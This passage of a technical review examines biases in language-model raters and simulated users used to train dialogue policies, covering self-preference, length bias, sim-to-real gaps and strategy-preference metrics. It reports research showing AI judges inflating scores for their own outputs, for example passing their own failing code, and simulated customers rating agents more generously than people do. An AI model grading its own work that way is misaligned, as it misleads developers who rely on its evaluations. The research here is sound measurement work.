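The calculated columns were derived from the published win rates and average ranks. Opus picked its own answers almost every time, but the other raters also ranked them near the top. Sol picked its own answers less often than Opus did, but ranked them three places higher than the other raters did.

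Rank bias has weaknesses too. No answer can rank above first, so 0.97 is almost the largest value Opus could have received. The Qwen figures may be partly noise, because a rater that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average, well above where the others put Qwen's. Random ranking can't explain the results for the best models, because it would lower the ranks of their answers.

The other raters' scores are not ground truth either. A blinded review by physicians was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published, and Sol may detect merits in its own answers that the other raters miss. But this would explain the whole pattern only if all eight models detected merits in their own answers that the other raters missed.

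### Self-preference in conversations

The same researchers repeated the test with conversations, which are closer to what a dialogue critic reads. Each of the eight models played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, and Mistral Small 3.1, from a fifth model family, always played the patient. A full conversation had eight turns, four from each side. The raters read the first two, four, six or all eight turns and scored only the doctor.

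The average rank bias was 0.57 places at two turns, 0.53 at four, 0.62 at six and 0.61 at eight. These differences could be due to chance, so self-preference did not clearly change with conversation length. The bias was about half as large as for single answers, and Sol's fell from 2.94 to an average of 0.89. One possible reason is that the same patient model wrote half of every transcript, leaving less text for a rater to favour as its own.

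Win rates would have exaggerated the fall in Qwen3.5 122B's bias towards itself. The model ranked first as a doctor over two turns and last over eight, and its own-win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41, so it still favoured itself at eight turns, but a developer tracking the own-win rate would have thought it had stopped.

### Recognition, familiarity and uncertainty

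Two papers from 2024 proposed the explanations for self-preference that researchers still debate. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Without special training, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, and found that self-preference rose and fell with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

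Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued for familiarity instead. They used pairs of chatbot replies with human votes and asked how often a rater agreed with people, depending on whether people had preferred the rater's own reply:

bias = P(rater agrees | people preferred its reply) − P(rater agrees | people preferred the other reply)

For GPT-4 this was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52. To find the cause, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Most of the raters they tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and most did so to about the same degree whether or not the reply was their own. On this account, a rater favours its own text because it is the kind of text the rater would produce. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the rater with the largest bias, because its perplexity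 values were not available.

Later work raised the simpler possibility that the rater can't tell which reply is better. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controlled for this by replacing the rater's inferior reply with an equally inferior one from another model. It counted as self-preference only how much more often the rater picked its own inferior reply than the other model's.

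On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior replies an average 37.6% chance of being better, of which 4.9 percentage points remained after the control. For the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the average was 22.3%, and 11.9 points remained. The larger model therefore made fewer such mistakes, but a larger share of them came from self-preference. The bias lost statistical significance in about half of the experiments. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the results for individual models are more reliable.

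*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without using text the models had written. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models showed almost no self-preference (0.003 points) after adjustment for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the raters. This figure excludes two raters that gave nearly every set similar scores, and including them raises it to 0.18 points.

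Wataoka and colleagues explain self-preference by how probable a text is, and this result doesn't refute them because every model used the same sentences. The result is consistent with the idea that much of self-preference comes from models favoring their own writing style.

The results changed when Chae and colleagues labelled each set as either the rater's "own selection" or the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. Raters scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, regardless of who had chosen it. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten raters gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

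By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues added the models' real names to the medical answers, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results may be compatible, since "your own" directly identifies the rater as the author, while a model may not connect a product name with itself. In either case, hiding the names leaves most of the bias in place, so a critic can favor its own text without being told that it wrote it.

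Precise criteria don't remove self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with a scoring rubric as without one. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from other model families, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The cause may be repeated error rather than taste, since a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when checking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' raters similarly had trouble judging errors they couldn't fix.

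The effect on a dialogue policy depends on what the rater compares. In PPDPP's training, ChatGPT writes every system utterance, whichever strategy the policy picks. If the critic adds the same bonus to all of ChatGPT's conversations, no strategy gains an advantage, but the bonus could push a score over the success threshold and end a session too early. The bonus may also differ between strategies, since a critic that rates familiar text higher could favour strategies that lead to familiar phrases. When a developer compares systems built on different models, the bonus directly affects the comparison.

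### Raters from other families and panels

The simplest remedy is to exclude each model's ratings of its own work. In the medical rankings, Sol came fourth when all eight raters were counted, with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Sonnet at 4.39. Without each model's ranking of itself, Sol's average becomes about 4.7 and Sonnet's about 4.5, so they swap places.

The replacement should also come from a different model family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that wrote and rated image captions. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that reused parts of its training, and models based on Qwen tended to favour one another. Choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee independence, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other.

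Using a panel of raters reduces the effect of any one rater's bias. If one of eight raters ranks its own answer 2.94 places too high, the panel's average moves by only 0.37. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of five models from different families on a test of instruction-following. The vote was at least as accurate as each member and reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Most of the benefit came from including good raters, and diversity of families mattered less.

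Koyama and colleagues reported a larger improvement. Their measure of self-preference adjusts for the strictness of each rater and the quality of each model's captions, and 0 means no self-preference. Three single raters scored between 1.08 and 3.03, and a panel of five scored 0.15. The panel agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o alone on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1) and slightly less well on another (59.0 against 61.5). But the researchers used thousands of human judgments to set the panel's weights, and singled out this version because its bias was closest to zero. An ordinary vote among models may do less well, and the result may not hold for counselling or negotiation, which are very different from captioning.

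A panel can't remove a preference that most of its members have. Three of Soumik's five raters favoured padded answers, so a majority vote among them would probably favour padding too.

### When people share the preference

In *PRISM-X*, human ratings favored long replies about as much as GPT-4o's did, so GPT-4o had no length bias relative to people. But if people also choose a padded answer that tells them nothing new, both their ratings and GPT-4o's reward something other than quality.

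To separate the two problems, a developer needs to compare the rater with people, and people with some standard other than their ratings. Soumik made the first comparison for formatting. Four of the five raters chose text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose in 73–97% of cases. The fifth, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of cases, and two human annotators did so in 57%. The annotators saw only 30 pairs, and one of them was Soumik, but the results suggest that the four raters exaggerate a mild human preference.

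The second comparison is harder, as the medical study shows. An answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the model that wrote it. In conversations, doubling the length of the doctor's text was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places. The longer answers may have contained more useful advice or only more words. If physicians turn out to prefer them too, that will show that the raters share their taste, but not that patients would be better off.

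Collecting more human ratings won't correct the bias toward longer replies, because human raters share it. Length-controlled scores may agree less with human ratings but be a better guide to quality. Developers of dialogue systems can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting every reply to the same length, such as one or two sentences, so that a policy gains little from choosing strategies that take more words.

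## How simulated users differ from people in conversation

A simulated user's preferences can influence a dialogue policy even if it never gives a score, because they affect what it reveals before anyone asks, when it objects, when it gives in, and whether it leaves. Suppose a simulated customer puts the order number, the fault and the refund it is requesting into its first message. A policy trained with this customer gains nothing by asking questions, and is penalized for asking them if each turn carries a penalty, as in PPDPP. If the customer responds with interest to every sales pitch, the policy learns to pitch. As with the easily comforted patient, an accurate critic would not correct this.

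Most simulated users are role-playing simulators, which are general assistant models instructed to act as a user. In *PRISM-X*, they flattered the assistant more than real participants did, but those conversations had no task that could succeed or fail. Experiments in customer service and sales show how such differences between simulated and real users change the outcome.

### Customer service with real people

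τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the customer a goal with conditions, such as exchanging a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is in stock. The system is an agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as converse. It looks up and changes records in a database and must follow the company's rules. A language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent supplied any information the task required. The reward is 1 if so and 0 if not. The customer gives no rating, so the simulated customer can bias this reward only through its behaviour.

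*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers on the same tasks with the same agent (GPT-5.2). The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer from written instructions, with three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The researchers compared the two groups' messages mainly by counting words and patterns.

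People gave information in small pieces. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B, a small model built to simulate users, included an average of 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each tried to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, while GPT-4o put them in a polite sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found GPT-4o's order at once but failed to identify the person and asked again. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. Both gave the same name and postcode, so some of the extra turns may have come from the agent's trouble with terse messages, which this simulated customer did not expose.

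People also reveal their wishes gradually when planning. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. People mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups talked to different mixes of assistant models, which matters less for opening requests than for later behaviour.

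Some simulated users hedge more often than people do, and others less often. Zhou and colleagues found hedging, such as "maybe" or "I think", in 14.6% of GPT-4o's messages and 7.3% of people's. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3.0% of its messages. It used words expressing certainty in 10.6%, while people used them in 1.0%.

When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to accuse or insist, while many simulated users tried another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the person bluntly repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just described as a different trip. The percentages cover all messages, not just those after an agent's mistake, so they reflect how users behave in general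 more than how they respond to errors. However, on a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when the users were people. It did better when users were simulated by most of the general-purpose models, completing 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four models trained to simulate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

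### Sounding human and producing human results

Zhou and colleagues averaged six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, and the other two cover agreement on the agent's success rate and agreement on ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

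A simulated user can have a low overall score and still produce realistic success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall. But when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with Gemini and with people differed by an average of 8.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can also write messages that seem human to a language model acting as judge, yet use a less varied vocabulary than people do.

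Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested this prompt on the subset of 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that came in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
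| Messages with hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that changed approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average gap in agent success | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Overall score | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The revised prompt improved the first two habits in the table and made the rest worse. It told the simulator to show frustration, but the simulator used less emotional language than before. This test covered only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt may exist. Still, a developer who checked only politeness would have adopted the revised prompt, even though it made the simulator worse at predicting the agent's success.

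Simulated users also gave the agent better ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the participants about the same conversations, though it had only read the transcripts. Its ratings were on average 1.11 steps higher on whether the agent seemed human (no, partially or yes) and 0.83 steps higher, out of a possible four, on whether it would use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

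τ-bench's own reward is a poor substitute for these ratings. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a 1. Neither side is always right. A customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record, and the reward gives no separate credit for a correct refusal, which a customer may reasonably count as a failure.

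### Which tasks and which people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate of the agent, GPT-4o, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

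For the comparison with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded: never, once, and so on up to five times. They took three tasks from each of these six levels and measured the average gap as

gap = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with the simulated userᵢ|

where *i* is the difficulty level and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. Among American participants the gap was 15.1 points. Overall success looked much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation, because errors at different levels partly cancelled. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

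Part of the first result is probably chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), which would make the task look impossible when tasks are sorted by those five runs. Chance explains the second result less well. The agent averaged 67.8% across all the retail tasks with the same simulated customer, so tasks at the 60% level would tend to score slightly higher on a repeat, but success fell by 21 points with people. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could have a large effect.

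Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap of 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer. Their measure of difficulty is less subject to chance because it averages over many simulated users, and they also used more tasks and a stronger agent. So it is uncertain how much of the 15.1-point gap would remain in a larger experiment.

The fit also varied between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own grammar and vocabulary. In the other countries they recruited only people aged 18 to 34, so the table covers that age group.

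| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The simulated customer is the same in every row, and it most resembled speakers of Standard American English. Differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a statistically reliable difference between the two American groups overall and in the two older age groups, but not among people aged 18 to 34. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE, and the gaps from simulation were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although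 the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall difference remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, for example by changing the wrong item.

Telling the model whom to imitate gave mixed results. When the researchers gave the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the gap for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. A Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Asking for less politeness reduced the gap for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, and increased it for the other two groups. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after each prompt change. The request for less politeness alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another difficulty level.

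Both τ-bench experiments asked people to play customers, which may have made them worse customers than they would be in real life. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. Some people misunderstand or omit things when shopping for themselves, but a participant can also forget a condition that matters to them only because it is in their instructions. Someone who wanted the product would be less likely to forget it. Since each participant was told what to want, neither experiment could show whether simulated users lose interest when real people do.

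### Customers who decide not to buy

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who were spending their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service used a language model to sell its packages to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Chen obtained 2,790 of the sales conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment.

The experiment stopped each conversation at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the real parent's messages. A simulated parent received the conversation up to that point and a profile of the real parent, and wrote the next message. Another language model then assigned the real and simulated messages each to a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated message's stage number minus the real message's. In one case the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting, and the simulated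 parent asked the price, which counts as considering, so the bias was +3.

Across 374 conversations, split about evenly between buyers and non-buyers, the average bias was +0.24. It was +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and simulated ones in 13.5%. They were considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones, and on the point of buying in 4.3% of both. The simulation therefore replaced refusals with questions about price and other signs of interest, but it did not turn non-buyers into buyers.

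Chen concludes that the simulation reproduced buyers almost exactly, but the average bias is small because larger errors largely cancel. The bias for buyers was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. Simulated buyers were also considering a purchase in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers. In both groups, simulated users showed more interest than real ones for most of the conversation.

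The difference between real and simulated customers depended on what the seller had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. When the seller pressed for a decision, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated customers 10.7%. Chen did not train a policy on these replies, but for a policy rewarded for signs of interest, pitching would be much more effective in simulation than with the service's customers.

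Chen also tried a prompt that allowed the simulated parent to be cold, impatient or uninterested. This brought the average bias down from +0.24 to −0.04. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but for buyers it became −0.19, so the difference between the two groups hardly changed (0.30 before and 0.29 after). Chen argues from this that the prompt got the simulated parent to refuse, but not in the right cases, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

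That conclusion depends on a standard that even a perfect simulator couldn't meet. Imagine 100 customers whose conversations have been identical so far. Half now write "Busy" and never pay, and the other half ask the price and later pay. Nothing in the conversation shows which kind of customer the simulator is playing, so a perfect simulator should give each reply half the time. Its average stage is then 1.5 for both groups, which is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers, even though it reproduces the population exactly. Chen replies to this kind of objection that the model sees the same conversation as the customer, but customers also know their savings and whether they have already lost interest.

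The average over all customers is a fairer test if buyers and non-buyers appear in their real proportions. Only 28% of the service's customers bought, but about half of Chen's sample did. Reweighting the published figures to match the real proportions gives a bias of about +0.31 with the ordinary prompt and +0.02 with the prompt that allowed disinterest. By this measure, allowing disinterest worked well, at least for the average stage of a single reply.

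The experiment stopped conversations only at points where the real customer had written something, so it never compared a simulated reply with silence and doesn't measure walking away, despite the title. The results cover single messages from one service, and language models assigned the stages, which people have not yet checked. The excess of interest did appear again when DeepSeek's model wrote the replies and when it assigned the stages.

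### Assistant training as an explanation

Chen blames the way developers train assistants. They reward a model for being helpful and responsive and for moving a conversation forward, and give it few examples of someone who says "Busy" and stops replying. When the same model plays a customer, it stays cooperative. This explanation is plausible and would account for the politeness and interest in all these experiments, but none of them tests it directly.

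Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models hold group chats in assigned roles. The chats were more positive in tone than human ones and had fewer words of disagreement. To look for the cause in the data that developers use to train models, they examined two collections of rated replies, the original PRISM data and UltraFeedback. They called a reply "preferred" if its score was above the midpoint of the scale, and measured its tone with a program that scores emotional language. In both collections the preferred replies were more positive than the others, and the difference was larger in PRISM.

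This correlation doesn't prove that the raters liked positive language. The preferred and dispreferred replies didn't have to answer the same question, so the preferred group could include a helpful answer about a birthday party and the dispreferred group a poor answer about a bereavement. An apology for being unable to help may contain negative words but deserve its low score because it is useless. UltraFeedback's scores came from a language model, so only PRISM provides evidence about what people prefer. With more than 130,000 replies in the smaller collection, even a tiny difference can be statistically reliable.

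The correlation also does not show that training on these ratings makes a simulated customer agreeable. Bian and colleagues did not train a model on either collection, and they call the link correlational. A preference for cheerful assistants could make a model cheerful when it answers questions without affecting how it plays a customer. Bian and colleagues also found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. Those two are also assistants, so assistant training alone doesn't determine the tone. A direct test would give the same customer's history to one model before and after training on human preferences, then compare each version's next message with the customer's real one.

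Chen's second prompt provides some evidence that training left the model able to play an uninterested customer, though it did so too rarely by default. The same model that had turned refusals into questions about price showed about the right amount of reluctance once its instructions allowed it. A developer can change that default with a sentence or two, but cannot tell how much reluctance is right without records of real customers.

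## Measuring a preference for certain dialogue strategies

A policy trained with simulated customers like Chen's would probably pitch too often. To detect such a habit, a developer needs to measure how unevenly the policy chooses strategies, and usually needs some better choice to compare it with. *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure and applied it to general assistant models that had not been trained in simulation. Several later papers have adopted the measure.

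### Strategy preference bias

The calculation starts from real conversations in ESConv. At a point where the human supporter is about to speak, the model reads the conversation so far and picks a strategy. The count wᵢⱼ is the number of times the model picked strategy *i* where the human used strategy *j*. Kang and colleagues treat each disagreement as a game that *i* won against *j*, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Each strategy gets a preference score pᵢ, such that

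P(*i* beats *j*) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

No direct formula gives the scores. The program sets them all to 1 and then repeatedly applies an update that Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, showed to be much faster than the traditional one:

new pᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)] ÷ [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

The top line grows when the model picks *i* in place of other strategies, and the bottom line grows when it picks something else where the human used *i*. After 20 rounds, the program scales the scores so that their mean is 1. Strategy preference bias, B, is their standard deviation:

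B = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² ÷ N )

where N is the number of strategies. Suppose there are three strategies and the model disagrees with the human supporters 60 times:

| | Human used reassurance | Human used a question | Human used a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picked reassurance | – | 24 | 24 |
| Model picked a question | 5 | – | 5 |
| Model picked a suggestion | 1 | 1 | – |

In the first round every pᵢ + pⱼ is 2, so the new score for reassurance is (12 + 12) ÷ (2.5 + 0.5) = 8. Further rounds and the final scaling bring the three scores to 2.4, 0.5 and 0.1. They fit the table exactly: reassurance should beat questions with probability 2.4 ÷ 2.9, or 0.83, and it won 24 of 29 such disagreements. The bias is

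B = √( (1.4² + 0.5² + 0.9²) ÷ 3 ) ≈ 1.0

The dashes stand for cases where the model and the human agreed. These cases cancel out of the equations, so B would still be 1.0 if the model had also agreed with the humans 10,000 times. B measures how lopsided a model's disagreements are, so a model can have a high B even if it rarely disagrees with humans. Kang and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately, mainly as macro F1, which scores the model on each strategy and averages the scores (here out of 100).

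### The ceiling on B

B is highest when one strategy has the entire total of N and the others have 0. The favoured strategy then contributes (N − 1)² to the sum, and each of the other N − 1 strategies contributes 1:

maximum B = √( ((N − 1)² + (N − 1)) ÷ N ) = √(N − 1)

The maximum of B, √(N − 1), is 1.41 for three strategies, 2.65 for ESConv's eight, 3.16 for the 11 in price negotiation and 3.87 for 16. A B of 1.0 is 71% of the maximum with three strategies but only 38% with eight, so raw values from different tasks are not comparable. Dividing by the maximum at least puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

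Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured B for Qwen2.5-7B in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*. B was 2.22 on the ESConv dataset (84% of the maximum for that dataset) and 3.87 on ExTES, a dataset with 16 strategies (100% of the maximum).

Qwen cannot have picked the same strategy every time on ExTES, although its B of 3.87 suggests that it did. Its macro F1 was 13.57, and a model with only one answer could score at most 100 ÷ 16, or 6.25. The fitting method probably explains the high B. As Newman points out, a competitor that wins every game gets an infinite score. If Qwen picked its favourite strategy every time the reference supporter did, and sometimes when the supporter didn't, that strategy never lost a disagreement. After scaling, its score would make up the whole total and push B to the ceiling, however varied Qwen's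 other choices were. Newman keeps the scores finite by adding a mild prior assumption about them. Kang and colleagues' formula has no such assumption, so values of B near the ceiling need checking against the raw counts.

### Entropy and convergence

Shannon entropy needs only the policy's own choices. If qᵢ is the share of turns in which the policy uses strategy *i*, then

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A policy that uses three strategies 50%, 25% and 25% of the time has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Using one strategy all the time gives 0, and using N strategies equally often gives the maximum, log₂ N, which is 3 bits for eight strategies.

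Here too, the list of strategies affects the result. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) compared agents that asked for donations using a short or a long list of strategies. The agents with the long list made less diverse choices than an agent with the short list when diversity was calculated over all available strategies, but their diversity was fairly high when it was calculated over only the strategies they used.

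The convergence score measures how similar two distributions of strategy choices are, for example those of one policy trained with two different simulated users. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, define it as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies. If the policy asks questions 80% of the time and reassures 20% of the time after training with one user, and does the reverse after training with the other, each distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Their average, an even split, has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.28 and the convergence score is 0.72. Distributions with no strategy in common score 0, and identical distributions score 1, even if they reflect the same bad habit.

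### ChatGPT's preference for reassurance

Kang and colleagues tested 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 4,833 situations from ESConv. ChatGPT chose affirmation and reassurance in 64.0% of them, compared with 17.9% for the human supporters. It asked a question in 1.4%, compared with 16.6% for the supporters. The preference scores were 4.49 for reassurance and 0.12 for questions, and B was 1.38. In the paper's examples, most models expressed empathy before learning enough about the problem.

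The researchers then tried six methods of reducing the bias. They expected that a model would need outside help, by analogy with the contact hypothesis in social psychology, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice. In three of the methods, ChatGPT worked alone. It revised its reply directly, revised it after writing feedback on it (self-refinement), or described the user's state before replying. The other three added commonsense inferences from a model called COMET, four example conversations, or a separate strategy planner. Annotators compared replies from four of the six methods with those of unmodified ChatGPT.

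| Change to ChatGPT | Macro F1 | B | New reply preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.50 | 1.38 | – | – |
| Direct revision | 13.40 | 1.60 | – | – |
| Self-refinement | 12.37 | 1.53 | 50.5% | 24.5% |
| Describing the user's state | 9.55 | 1.56 | – | – |
| COMET | 12.78 | 0.95 | 52.1% | 20.5% |
| Four examples | 16.91 | 0.82 | 57.2% | 18.2% |
| Strategy planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 61.1% | 25.0% |

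The planner was a small model, LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on the human supporters' choices with every strategy equally represented. It chose the strategy and ChatGPT only wrote the reply, so 0.36 is the planner's bias. ChatGPT's own preference had not changed, but it no longer affected the choice. Macro F1 and B were exactly the same when the planner chose strategies for LLaMA2-70B.

Self-refinement doesn't always increase the bias. Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered B on ESConv from 2.22 to 1.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.34 to 1.36 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and raised macro F1 for both. It barely changed B on ExTES. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that models can't reduce their own bias may therefore hold only for the models they tested.

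More outside help wasn't always better either. ChatGPT's B rose again when the prompt contained more than eight examples. Its preference for reassurance kept falling, but it increasingly chose the catch-all category, "others". This change from one preference to another can't be seen from B alone.

### What the human evaluation adds

The comparisons in the table cover 100 sampled dialogues. Three annotators recruited online judged each one on whether the person seeking help would accept the reply without discomfort, whether it would improve their mood, and whether it took their state into account. The researchers developed these criteria with psychologists, and the satisfaction percentages combine all three criteria.

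Annotators preferred the self-refined replies to the originals by about two to one, although self-refinement had raised B and lowered accuracy. Kang and colleagues emphasise that COMET did better than self-refinement with a lower B and similar accuracy, but COMET's share of wins was only 1.6 points higher, and the annotators never compared the two directly. The planner and the four examples improved both accuracy and B, so their results can't show which improvement mattered.

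A second evaluation measured the share of replies that scored below 3 out of 5, which the researchers considered poor enough to make the person feel worse. This share was 16.7% for ChatGPT alone, 21.2% with direct revision, 17.4% with self-refinement and 8.0% with the planner. The share fell to 3.8% when ChatGPT received the strategy the human supporter had used. The planner's result is encouraging, but the 0.7-point rise with self-refinement is too small to support the claim that more bias leads to more poor replies.

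Better strategy choices also had little effect on average ratings. In a separate test, ChatGPT's replies scored 3.92 out of 5 with randomly chosen strategies, 4.00 with its own choices and 4.06 with the human supporters' choices. Perhaps a model that writes well can make most strategies acceptable for one turn. Poor choices, such as never asking what happened, could still add up over a conversation, but ratings of single replies can't show that.

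### Even choices can be random

Low bias and high entropy don't show that a policy's choices depend on the conversation. The table applies the three measures to policies on Kang and colleagues' 4,833 situations, including two imaginary policies whose choices don't depend on what the user says. Convergence compares each policy's distribution with the human supporters'. Apart from the models' accuracy and two of the B values, the figures are calculated from the published shares and preference scores.

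| Policy | B | Entropy (bits) | Convergence with humans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.38 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 20.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.47 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 17.5% |
| Random, all strategies equally likely | 0.47 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 12.5% |
| Random, with human frequencies | 0 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 13.9% |

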